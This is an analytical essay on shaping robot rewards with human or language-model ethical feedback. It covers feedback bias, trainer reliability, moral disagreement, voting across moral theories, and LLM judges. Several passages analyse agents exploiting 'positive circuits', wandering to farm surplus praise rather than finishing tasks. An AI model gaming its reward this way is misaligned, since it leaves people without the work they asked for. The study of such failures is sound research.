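In the human policy estimated from four people at the start square, the protected cell has a probability of 0.25 per cent because none of the four entered it. They may have missed it by chance. If all four directions were harmless and people picked one at random, there would be a 91 per cent chance that four people left at least one untried. Wu and Lin's formula gives any untried direction 0.25 per cent or less in such a case. With the lower threshold at 1 per cent, an agent that favoured an untried direction would receive a penalty.

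More data would fix this if the designer used the observed proportions, because after 20 people the chance that nobody has tried a given harmless direction is 0.3 per cent. But the formula exaggerates small leads, so more data makes the problem worse. In a square with two equally popular exits, an exit falls below the threshold if it trails the other by two votes or more. The chance that this happens to one of them is 62.5 per cent after four people, 92 per cent after 100 and 99 per cent after 10,000.

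Observed proportions avoid that problem, but they still measure how often people do something, not whether it is wrong. Suppose five people in every 1,000 take a ramp beside a flight of steps because they use wheelchairs. The ramp's share stays at 0.5 per cent however many people pass, so the method penalises a wheeled robot for using the ramp, even though the robot needs it for the same reason they do. Wrong acts can also be common. Suppose 600 drivers in 1,000 speed on an empty road, and 700 pedestrians in 1,000 walk past somebody who has fallen. The table shows the shaping reward for each act with thresholds of 1 and 80 per cent. It assumes two options in each case and an agent that is more inclined than people to take the ramp or stop to help, and less inclined to speed.

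| Act | People who do it, per 1,000 | Wu and Lin's formula | Observed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the ramp | 5 | Penalty | Penalty |
| Speeding on an empty road | 600 | Bonus | None |
| Stopping for somebody who has fallen | 300 | Penalty | None |

The formula turns a majority of 600 to 400 into near certainty, so a careful agent earns a bonus whenever it speeds. On a street where most people walk past, the method would punish the agent for stopping, even though the bonus was meant to teach acts like that.

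Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. To avoid penalising the ramp, the designer would have to set the lower threshold under 0.5 per cent. But Wu and Lin's simulated walkers, whose rules were meant to be ethical, disregarded the rule about quiet babies 5 per cent of the time. If real people break rules that often, a plainly wrong act can be more common than an innocent one, and no threshold will classify both correctly.

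Recording more facts about each person helps with the ramp. If the state included whether somebody was on wheels, the data would show that nearly everybody on wheels takes the ramp, but 1,000 passers-by would include only five such people. More facts may not help with speeding, because the drivers may have no good reason to speed.

### Whose behaviour the records contain

Wu and Lin say that collecting data from people with diverse goals minimises biases unrelated to ethics. This works for biases that come from the goals, such as when everyone in the data is walking to the same café.

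Mixing records from people with different goals doesn't remove habits that people keep whatever their goal. Drivers with different destinations speed on the same road, so mixing their records leaves speeding as common as before. Harmless customs, such as walking on the left, also remain, and the agent would learn them as if they were moral rules.

People with different goals may still be alike in other ways. Records from a shopping district leave out people who can't easily get there, and a thousand different errands by people who climb stairs contain no wheelchair routes. Recording more errands by the same people doesn't supply the missing data.

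Diverse goals can even produce a bias. Suppose 100 people pass through the start square. Thirty cut through the protected cell, and the other 70 avoid it and split 25, 25 and 20 among the three other directions, depending on their goals. Crossing leads by five votes, so the formula gives it a probability above 99.99 per cent, and the robot can earn a bonus for crossing a cell that 70 per cent of people avoided. Had those 70 shared a goal, they would all have gone the same way and outvoted the others. The formula therefore works only if the most popular single action is ethical, which may not be the case even when most people behave ethically. The more harmless options there are, the fewer people it takes to make an unethical action the most popular.

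Using observed proportions would remove the bonus in this case, but it would also remove the penalty, since 30 per cent is far above the lower threshold. The robot would then follow its task reward and cross. With a lower threshold of 1 per cent, the penalty applies only if fewer than one person in 100 crosses.

### People who praise more than they blame

A designer who asks people for approval and disapproval doesn't have to infer ethics from their habits, but this feedback has its own bias. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a computer game. The robot had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven, in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. The participants couldn't give orders and could only send ratings from −1 to 1 with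 the mouse, at any moment. They were paid $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could then bake alone, and all but one succeeded.

On average, 69.8 per cent of the messages were positive. Most participants leaned towards praise even in the first quarter of their sessions, before the robot was mostly doing the right thing. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, cite a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 participants did so. They found the same tendency in their own earlier data, from 27 people who had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 who had taught one to drive a car up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than blame in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised more than they criticised even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

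Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or people may stop criticising the robot because criticism seems to have no effect. The algorithm adjusts an estimate, but the robot carries on as before. To test the second explanation, the researchers planned to have the robot undo its last action when criticised.

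The two explanations call for different corrections. Encouragement makes every comment more positive, and a designer might subtract the excess. But if people have given up on criticism, objections are missing, and subtraction won't recover them. This is like the case of a person who objects to only one crossing in ten.

Surplus positive feedback does harm when an agent adds up its feedback. If people's general friendliness is worth $b$ per step, an extra harmless step takes 1 from the robot's total reward and adds $b$. Once $b$ exceeds 1, the robot gains by wandering and has no reason to reach its goal. Knox and Stone call a loop that yields repeated net reward a "positive circuit" and looked for such loops in real feedback. They first took the 19 models of human feedback from the hill-climbing car and trained new agents on them with different discount factors. With no discounting, all 19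 models led to the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. The agents that failed generally collected more predicted approval than those that succeeded.

Those trainers had taught an agent that maximized only the next piece of feedback, and they may have adapted to it. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which online workers trained an agent live, with one of five discount factors between 0 and 1. The workers guided a robot to water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest path took 19 moves. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained. Their agents succeeded less often as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 trainers gave feedback that contained at least one positive circuit. Some trainers did adapt. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more blame than praise, and one at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.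 But half of the trainers who gave mostly blame still created a positive circuit. Neither experiment included a task reward, whose penalty for each step would offset mild praise.

### Re-centring the feedback

One way to correct a bias toward positive feedback is to subtract the surplus. Suppose a friendly person says "good" (+1.5) after every harmless step and "bad" (−1.5) only after the step into the protected cell.

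| | Shortcut | Detour | Each extra harmless step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feedback added to the task reward | 19 | 23 | +0.5 |
| The same, after subtracting 1.5 from every comment | 16 | 17 | −1 |

With the raw feedback, the robot earns more reward for the detour than for the shortcut, but it earns the most by wandering. After the subtraction, it takes the detour and gains nothing by lingering.

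The designer doesn't know that 1.5 is the right amount to subtract and would probably estimate it from the average comment. That works if the robot already takes the detour, because every comment is then 1.5. If the robot always crosses, it gets one "bad" and one "good" per trip, so the average is zero and subtracting it does nothing to stop the wandering. If the person comments only on crossings and says "bad" every time, the average equals the penalty, and subtracting it leaves no penalty at all. Re-centring on the average assumes that the robot's average act is morally neutral, which is least safe to assume when the robot is behaving badly and most needs correcting.

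The surplus can also change while the agent learns. In the study by Thomaz and colleagues, the number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although they had expected people to tire and comment less. By the third quarter, many participants were sending about one message per action. Several said they had realised their feedback was working. Bahrpeyma also lists feedback among the things that change during training. A surplus measured in the first hour may therefore underestimate the surplus in the third hour.

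Knox and Stone tried to correct the bias in a different way, by removing the end of the task. If a task never ends, every policy collects the surplus on every step, so adding a constant to all rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They repeated the maze experiment with a robot that went straight back to the start when it reached the water. Agents now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Of the 19 agents that people had trained successfully with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could also reach the water from ten squares off the best path, and 9 found a way round a new obstacle. No agent with a discount factor below 0.9 got round the obstacle, which suggests that looking further ahead helped agents learn the goal as well as the route.

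These agents could update their values for all 30 squares many times between moves, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mostly updated squares near the agent, the median agent took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, up from 70. They suspect that praise made familiar squares look attractive, so the agent stayed among them.

Removing the end also raises the penalty that ethics shaping needs. If the robot starts a new delivery as soon as it finishes one, and future rewards count almost fully, it should maximise its reward per step. With a penalty of $p$ for crossing, the shortcut earns $(19-p)/2$ per step and the detour earns $17/4$. The detour is better only when $p$ exceeds 10.5, up from 2 before, because each detour now delays all the deliveries that follow. The friendliness reward doesn't affect this comparison, since both routes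 gain the same $b$ per step.

### Disapproval of innocent acts

People sometimes object to things that aren't wrong. Suppose a crossing draws an objection with probability $q$, each of the detour's three ordinary squares draws a mistaken one with probability $f$, and every objection subtracts $p$. The shortcut is then worth $19 - qp$ on average and the detour $17 - 3fp$, so the detour is better when

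$$(q - 3f)\,p > 2$$

The table gives the result for a person who objects to 90 per cent of crossings.

| Chance of a mistaken objection on each detour square | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 2.2 |
| 0.1 | above 3.3 |
| 0.2 | above 6.7 |
| 0.3 | no penalty works |

When the rate of mistaken objections is 0.3, the detour attracts as many objections per trip as the shortcut, although each of its squares attracts only a third as many as the protected cell. Above 0.3, a larger penalty makes the shortcut look even better. Longer detours require a lower error rate. If the ethical route crossed nine ordinary squares, no penalty would work unless the rate of mistaken objections stayed below 10 per cent.

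People object to innocent acts partly because they react to what they expect. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the example of a child and a dog that have done nothing harmful yet but are strongly disapproved of for what they seem about to do. Praise can come early too. In Sophie's Kitchen, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf and the robot was facing it. No correct sequence of steps could have earned praise at that point, so Thomaz and colleagues read these messages as hints about what to pick up next, but the algorithm credited them to whatever the robot had just done.

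For the robot with two routes, an early "bad" may be applied to the step before the start square, which both routes share. The penalty then lowers both routes' scores by the same amount, so the shortcut stays 2 points ahead. If half of the objections to crossing come that early, only 45 per cent of crossings receive a penalty that lowers the shortcut's score relative to the detour's. For the detour to score higher, $p$ then has to exceed 4.4, even if nobody objects to the detour.

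*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* makes use of this habit by redesigning TAMER to accept feedback on intended actions as well as past ones. The test robot was Nexi, a wheeled humanoid that learned to move around people. An agent that can use warnings can learn to avoid harm without causing it first. This works only if the person reads the robot's intention correctly. Someone who wrongly expects the robot to enter the protected cell will object to an action it didn't intend.

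Objections can also come from dislike. Suppose a resident who lives beside the detour doesn't want robots near the door, although the corridor is open to everyone. If the resident objects on half of the trips and nobody else makes mistakes, the condition becomes $(0.9 - 0.5)p > 2$, so the penalty must exceed 5. If the resident objects every time, no penalty works, however accurate everybody else is.

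Like that resident, a learned judge may give the same wrong answer on every visit. Suppose a judge always flags the protected cell, and each harmless square has a 0.1 probability of being permanently flagged by mistake. There is a 73 per cent chance that all three detour squares are clear, in which case any penalty above 2 keeps the robot on the detour. In the other 27 per cent of cases, the detour incurs at least as much penalty as the shortcut on every trip, so no penalty works. If people made mistakes equally often but at random, a penalty above 2.9 would still keep the robot on the detour. A language model acting as the judge has the same problem if it favours options in certain positions, as the judge in *Just Ask Jev* did, because asking it again repeats the error.

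### Checking feedback against trusted judgements

A designer can measure these errors by asking a small panel of trusted people to judge a sample of squares and comparing their verdicts with the ordinary feedback. Suppose the ordinary feedback contains objections to 90 per cent of visits to wrong squares and 30 per cent of visits to innocent ones. The designer can then add $0.3p$ back to the reward for every ordinary or protected square the robot enters. The average penalty falls to zero on the detour and to $0.6p$ on the protected square, so any $p$ above 3.3 makes the robot take the detour, whereas no value of $p$ did before the correction.

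This assumes that people make mistakes at the same rate on the squares the panel didn't check. The resident by the detour breaks that assumption, and a random check of 40 squares in a building of 400 has only a 10 per cent chance of including the one by that door. Checking the squares on the robot's settled route works well for finding wrongs that a judge has missed, but it doesn't find mistaken objections, because the robot avoids the squares that people object to. The panel should therefore look first at the penalties that made the robot change its route. There will usually be few of them, and any that are mistaken are sending the robot the wrong way.

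The correction also depends on the panel's judgment. If its members share a prejudice with the people they are checking, the comparison will not detect it. If the panel and the residents hold different moral views, the comparison will count their disagreement as a mistake.

Instead of applying one correction to everybody, an agent can learn how reliable each person is and weigh their comments accordingly. The task reward is the easiest standard to check those comments against because it is always available, but it is the wrong one for ethics. The shortcut earns 2 more, so an honest objection to it contradicts the task reward, and the agent would learn to distrust people who object on ethical grounds. Satsangi and Behboudian's method has this effect when it drops an adviser whose recommendations lower the return.

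If the panel is the standard, a person's agreement with it can be used to set the consistency parameter $C$ for their comments. Someone who agrees with the panel on 90 of 100 squares has an estimated $C$ of 0.9, and each of their comments shifts the odds by a factor of 9. If they agree on 50, their comments carry no weight. If they agree on only 20, a "bad" from them is 4 to 1 evidence that the square is fine, which is useful if the person has confused the two buttons.

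A single number per person still does not capture local prejudice. If the resident judges 95 per cent of the building correctly and is wrong only about their own door, $C$ is 0.95, and four objections there give odds of 130,321 to 1 that the square is forbidden. The designer could estimate $C$ separately for each person and each kind of place, but each estimate needs around 100 checked comments to be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. For 50 people and 20 kinds of place, that is 100,000 checks. The panel could judge every square in a 400-square building with far less work.

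## Inconsistent signals and moral disagreement

Biased people are wrong in the same direction every time, but other people contradict themselves. Suppose someone watching the robot says "bad" after 60 per cent of its crossings and "good" after the rest, with no pattern, and each comment subtracts or adds $p$. On average a crossing loses $0.6p$ and gains $0.4p$, so the net penalty is $0.2p$. The shortcut is worth $19 - 0.2p$, and the detour is better only when $p$ exceeds 10. If the person says "bad" with probability $q$, the condition is

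$$p > \frac{2}{2q-1}$$

For $q = 0.9$ the penalty must exceed 2.5, and for $q = 0.55$ it must exceed 20. At 0.5 the comments cancel out, so no penalty is large enough. Below 0.5, a larger $p$ raises the shortcut's expected reward. Most of the increase in the required penalty comes from the mistaken praise. If the person in the example stayed silent instead of saying "good", a penalty above 3.3 would be enough.

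Even a large enough penalty takes many comments to work reliably. With $p = 20$, the net penalty averages 4, but each comment raises or lowers the reward by 20, so it takes about 380 comments before their average puts the shortcut below the detour 98% of the time. With $p = 100$, it takes about 120.

A designer can avoid such penalties by treating the comments as labels, as policy shaping does. After 60 "bad" comments and 40 "good" ones, "bad" leads by 20. If each label is correct with probability $C = 0.6$, the odds that crossing is the wrong choice are $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. The designer can then fix the penalty at 3, but these odds are correct only if the value of $C$ is.

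### A wrong value of C

For the same four people at the start square, Wu and Lin's formula assigns a probability of $C^2$ to the detour, $C(1-C)$ to each of the other two directions, and $(1-C)^2$ to the protected cell. The table uses the same thresholds as before, 0.01 and 0.8.

| Assumed C | Detour | Each other direction | Protected cell | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.16 | None |
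| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | None |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | Bonus for the detour, penalty for the cell |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | The same, plus a penalty for both harmless directions |

The method penalises the protected cell and spares the harmless directions only if $C$ lies between 0.9 and about 0.99. Wu and Lin's 0.95 falls in that range, but they chose it without measuring how consistent people are.

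Overestimating $C$ is the more dangerous mistake when people give labels. If a person whose labels are correct 60 per cent of the time comments on five crossings, there is a 32 per cent chance that most of the comments are wrong. A designer who assumes $C = 0.95$ would then be at least 95 per cent sure of the wrong answer, although under the true value each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Underestimating $C$ mostly slows learning. If the true $C$ is 0.95 and the designer assumes 0.6, it takes about seven labels to move the odds as far as a single label should.

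### Estimating C from the comments

The algorithm of Griffith and colleagues must be given $C$ in advance and takes feedback from only one trainer. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) extended it to several trainers. The agent estimates each trainer's reliability while learning, so it can use feedback from reliable trainers without being misled by the others. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* uses the same approach.

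Nobody has recorded whether each action really is right, so the method treats that as a hidden variable and uses expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. Suppose a person has given an action $h^+$ "good" comments and $h^-$ "bad" ones. Using the current estimate of $C$, the algorithm calculates the probability $w$ that the action is right. It then re-estimates $C$ as the expected share of correct comments:

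$$C_{\text{new}} = \frac{w\,h^+ + (1-w)\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

The agent repeats the two steps until $C$ stops changing. Each action gives its own estimate. The agent averages these into one value per trainer and updates that value with a learning rate as more comments arrive.

This works well when a person has commented many times on the same action. For 100 comments split 60 to 40, the estimate is 0.6. For ten comments split six to four it is 0.5, because a fair coin would often produce a lead that small. Averaging the estimates across actions is misleading when each action has only two comments, since the estimate is 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they disagree. Someone who comments at random agrees with themselves half the time and so averages 0.75, while a person who is right 60 per cent of the time averages 0.76. Fitting one $C$ to all the actions together would avoid this problem, since two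 comments agree 52 per cent of the time when $C$ is 0.6 and 50 per cent when it is 0.5.

More comments won't reveal whether a person is reliable or has swapped the two buttons, because the comments are equally probable under $C$ and under $1-C$. The resident who objects every time the robot passes their door also gets an estimate of 1. The method measures how consistent people's comments are, and checking whether they are right requires an outside standard, such as the trusted panel.

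### A divided building

Now suppose 100 people watch the robot, and 60 always say "bad" when it crosses while 40 always say "good". The average penalty is again $0.2p$ and the threshold is again 10, although nobody has made a random error. The robot always crosses at $p = 9$, against the wishes of 60 people, and never crosses at $p = 11$, against the wishes of 40. The designer's choice of $p$ therefore determines which group gets its way, and averaging the comments doesn't produce a compromise.

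The designer can tell which situation applies by collecting repeated comments from the same people, since only undecided people contradict themselves. In the divided building, each person's estimated $C$ is close to 1. The labelling formula then fails, because it assumes that only one action is right and so counts the 40 as mistaken. With $C = 0.95$ and one label each, it gives odds of more than $10^{25}$ to 1 that crossing is wrong.

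Averaging people's actions can be worse than averaging the scores they assign to actions. Suppose half the residents would ask the owner and then cross, and the other half would take the detour to avoid disturbing the owner. If the state records only the robot's position, each trip by the first group adds two choices at the start square, asking and crossing, and each trip by the second group adds one, the detour. The three actions are then equally common. A robot that copied these proportions would cross without asking on a third of its trips, which all the residents think is wrong. On another sixth it would disturb the owner by asking and then take the detour anyway.

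Averaging scores for whole plans avoids that problem, because a plan that everyone scores above another also has the higher average. But the plan with the highest average may be one that nobody ranks first, and the averages depend on the units people use. If 40 of 100 residents rate the harm of crossing at 4 and the rest at 0, the average penalty is 1.6 and the robot crosses. If the same 40 use a scale ten times larger and rate it at 40, the average is 16 and the robot will walk up to 15 extra steps to avoid crossing.

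### Rival theories and their units

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied this problem with moral theories in place of people. Each theory $i$ has a function $W_i$ that scores acts and their immediate outcomes. The agent also has a credence $\kappa_i$ in each theory, meaning a degree of belief that it is correct, and the credences sum to 1. The designer might set them from personal conviction or from a survey. The obvious reward is the credence-weighted sum:

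$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i \kappa_i\,W_i(s,a,s')$$

Their test cases are versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. A runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent flips a switch, which sends it towards one person. Under utilitarianism, the score is based on everyone harmed, so doing nothing scores $-X$ and switching scores −1. Under their simple version of deontology, only harm caused by the agent matters, so doing nothing scores 0 and switching scores −1.

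With equal credences, the weighted sum is higher for switching when $X$ exceeds 2. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten does not change how deontology ranks the two acts, but switching then has the higher sum only when $X$ exceeds 11. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that neither version is more correct, because there may be no common unit for the number of people harmed and an agent's responsibility for harm.

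### Voting instead of averaging

They propose instead that each theory should have influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its scores. In their first method, Nash voting, a separate sub-agent represents each theory. Each sub-agent casts votes for or against each action, which use up a fixed budget, and the main agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The sub-agents learn by competing, ideally until none could do better by voting differently.

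In the simple trolley problem, the outcome under Nash voting did not depend on how many people were on the track. Both sub-agents used their whole voting budgets, so the theory with the higher credence won. When each run contained two trolley problems, and the sub-agents didn't know how many people the second would involve, they saved votes for it, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

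Nash voting also failed to compromise. In a second version of the problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism scores these options at −1, −2 and $-X$, and deontology scores them at −4, −1 and 0. Neither theory ranks switching first, but when $X$ exceeds 2, each ranks it above the other's first choice. Apart from a few artefacts, Nash voting chose only pushing or doing nothing.

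The second method, variance voting, removes the tactics. It computes each theory's Q-values under the agent's actual policy, subtracts their mean in each state and divides by their typical spread:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_i \kappa_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\mu_i(s)$ is the average Q-value over the actions in a state, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the Q-values around that average, averaged over the states the agent visits, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Once the variances stop changing, variance voting is again a weighted sum, and it sets each theory's weight to its credence divided by the spread of its Q-values.

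A one-choice version of the simple trolley problem, with $X$ drawn uniformly between 1 and 10, shows how the rule works. Utilitarianism then has a spread of 2.6 and deontology 0.5. With equal credences, the agent switches when $(X-1)/2.6$ exceeds $1/0.5$, or when $X$ exceeds about 6.2. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so the threshold stays the same. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, variance voting responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were similar.

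However, adding an option that nobody wants can change the agent's decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, scored at −300 by utilitarianism and −10 by deontology. In the single-choice version, this raises the utilitarian spread to about 140 and the deontological spread to 4.5. With equal credences, the agent now does nothing for every $X$ up to 10, because most of the utilitarian vote goes against doomsday. Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that some such flaw is unavoidable. If a deterministic voting rule ignores irrelevant alternatives and never picks an option that everyone thinks is worse than another, it must let one predetermined voter decide everything.

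Picking a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, avoids the theorem's limits but can miss a good compromise or act on a fringe view. If one theory scores three actions 0, 99 and 100 and another scores them 100, 99 and 0, the random rule never picks the middle action, which is nearly the best under both. A theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent that favours shutting down the internet would have a 63 per cent chance of being picked at least once in 1,000 decisions.

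Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant once on tiny grids, so their experiments illustrate the methods but don't show how reliable the methods are. In the divided building, variance voting would stop residents from gaining influence by using bigger numbers. But it would also give someone who mildly dislikes robots as much say as someone whose sleep the robot disturbs, if both residents' scores vary only with whether the robot crosses. Equal influence is a different ideal from influence in proportion to what people have at stake, which a designer can't provide without comparing the residents' scales.

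### Five viewpoints played by one language model

*AMULED* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2026) applies ethics shaping with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, in place of human judges. The model is given a text description of each situation and reasons about the choice from five viewpoints in turn (consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice). For each viewpoint, it then assigns the available actions degrees of belief that sum to 1.

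The system fuses the five sets of beliefs into a reward for each action, using a method designed for combining sensor readings. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, set out the steps:

1. Measure how far apart each pair of viewpoints is, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.
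2. Average each viewpoint's distance from the other four, and give it a credibility inversely proportional to that average.
3. Multiply the credibility by a measure of how spread out the viewpoint's beliefs are, so that undecided viewpoints count for more.
4. Average the five sets of beliefs with these weights.
5. Combine this average with itself four times by Dempster's rule, a formula for merging evidence, and scale the result to sum to 1.

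When each belief concerns a single action, the last step amounts to raising the weighted average beliefs to the fifth power and rescaling them. Suppose four viewpoints give the detour 0.6 and crossing 0.4, and the fifth gives the reverse. The fifth gets a weight of 1/17, instead of the 1/5 it would get in a plain average. The weighted average for the detour is 0.59, and the last step gives a reward of 0.86 for the detour and 0.14 for crossing.

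Two assumptions from sensor fusion are doubtful here. A sensor that disagrees with four others is probably broken, but a lone deontological objection may be the only judgment that takes into account that the owner has forbidden crossing. Dempster's rule also treats the inputs as independent evidence, whereas all five come from one language model. Dubey and colleagues initially weight the five viewpoints equally, so the choice of viewpoints also affects the result. Splitting care ethics into two similar viewpoints would have increased its influence, both by giving it a second share of the weight and because the two would tend to agree.

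The agent first learns the task from the task reward alone, which gives a base policy. It then continues training with a different reward:

$$r = -\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big) + r_{\text{fused}}$$

The KL term, which penalises the agent for moving away from its base policy, replaces the task reward. Dubey and colleagues found that $\lambda = 2.5$ gave the best trade-off. For a single choice, the optimal policy multiplies each base probability by $e^{r_{\text{fused}}/\lambda}$ and rescales. The fused rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at $\lambda = 2.5$ they can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the robot is 7.4 times as likely to take the shortcut as the detour, and fused rewards of 0.86 for the detour and 0.14 for the shortcut would lower that only to 5.6 times. The rewards can have a larger effect over many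 steps, but the method is better suited to tasks where the base policy gives the options similar probabilities than to tasks where the ethical route is clearly worse for the task.

Dubey and colleagues tested it on modified versions of Wu and Lin's milk and rescue tasks, running each set-up 50 times. The milk task used an 8 by 8 grid with five crying and six sleeping babies, and the rescue task used a five-lane road and drives of 300 steps. The researchers wrote the handcrafted agent's reward themselves. It was +1 for crying babies and −1 for sleeping babies in the milk task, and 400 for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane in the rescue task.

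| Agent | Steps to milk | Crying babies comforted | Sleeping babies woken | Collisions | People rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Handcrafted shaping reward | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| Synthetic "human" feedback | 14.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| AMULED | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| Care viewpoint alone | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
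| Told only to be "moral" | 15.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Majority vote of the five | 14.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Plain average of the five | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 12.2 |

In the headline results, AMULED comforted 63.1 per cent more crying babies than the "human" agent, woke 60.3 per cent fewer sleeping babies and rescued 38.4 per cent more people. No humans took part. The feedback came from random policies that the researchers programmed to favour the ethical actions, so the comparison can't show that a language model guides an agent better than people do. Dubey and colleagues call their validation technical and leave testing with real observers for later. The abstract reports a 5.1 per cent increase in path length, although in the results AMULED took fewer steps than the "human" agent.

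In the milk task, the handcrafted agent took the minimum 14 steps while comforting every crying baby and waking none, so behaving well didn't make the route longer. The driving task is harder, because rescues can conflict with avoiding cars. AMULED rescued more than twice as many people as the agent trained on the task alone, with one extra collision. The handcrafted reward led to many more rescues and 12.5 collisions. However, a reward smaller than 400 per rescue might have done better.

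Majority voting did not differ significantly from AMULED's more elaborate fusion on babies, collisions or rescues, and it led to fewer lane changes (42.5 against 54.2). The plain average was significantly worse than AMULED on babies but not on collisions or rescues. Using five viewpoints did help in the driving task, where each viewpoint alone led to more collisions than the five together.

The language model also made spatial mistakes. It sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right, wrote that waking the baby would go against its moral goals, and then chose to move right because that led towards the milk, although moving up would have brought it just as close. The shaping reward then favours the wrong move even if the stated reasons are sound. GPT-4o, a larger model, handled a similar prompt better. The choice of model also affected other results. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the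 car had 16.1 collisions, and with Llama 3.1 70B the robot took 20 steps to reach the milk. The longer route may be due to the reward, which is positive for every action and no longer includes a penalty for each step, so only the KL term discourages extra steps.

The beliefs may reflect the model more than the moral theory. Consequentialism judges acts by their results, yet the agent guided by it rescued only 6.9 people and still had 8.7 collisions. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, analysed the answers of 32 open models to trolley problems and found that confidence varied more across models than within moral dimensions. They attribute moral uncertainty in these systems mainly to how developers build and train them. When they made the models less certain by randomly switching off parts of them, the models' answers agreed better with human ones.

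### Consistent and wrong

A designer without a trusted panel might take a judge's consistency as evidence of its quality. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether training a language model to be more consistent also improves its moral judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that, in each one, no action could satisfy both duties. For each dilemma, a small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical frameworks. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and its preferences became the reward. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

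Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous scenarios from a separate benchmark, reversing the order of the options had changed its verdict 14.3 per cent of the time, and this fell to 6.6 per cent. Its judgement did not improve:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
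| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the most readily available premise, the one in the prompt. A judge like this might approve of the robot's "I take the quickest way to a waiting customer" every time, in any order, without considering what lies on that route. Expectation-maximisation would give this judge a $C$ near 1.

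The model's consistency did not even extend to judging. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, it contradicted itself on 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent. Two variants of the training, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also rewarded the model's hidden reasoning, gave the same split between consistency and judgement. The researchers ran each version once and trained only one size of model, so the pattern may differ in larger models.

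Accuracy fell on the fables, the only one of the three benchmarks with a single correct answer. A designer can run the same kind of test on acts that nearly everyone judges alike, such as robbing a pharmacy. But the protected cell has no agreed answer to test against when 60 residents object and 40 approve. The designer can therefore measure a judge's accuracy only on the agreed cases, and it may not carry over to the disputed ones.
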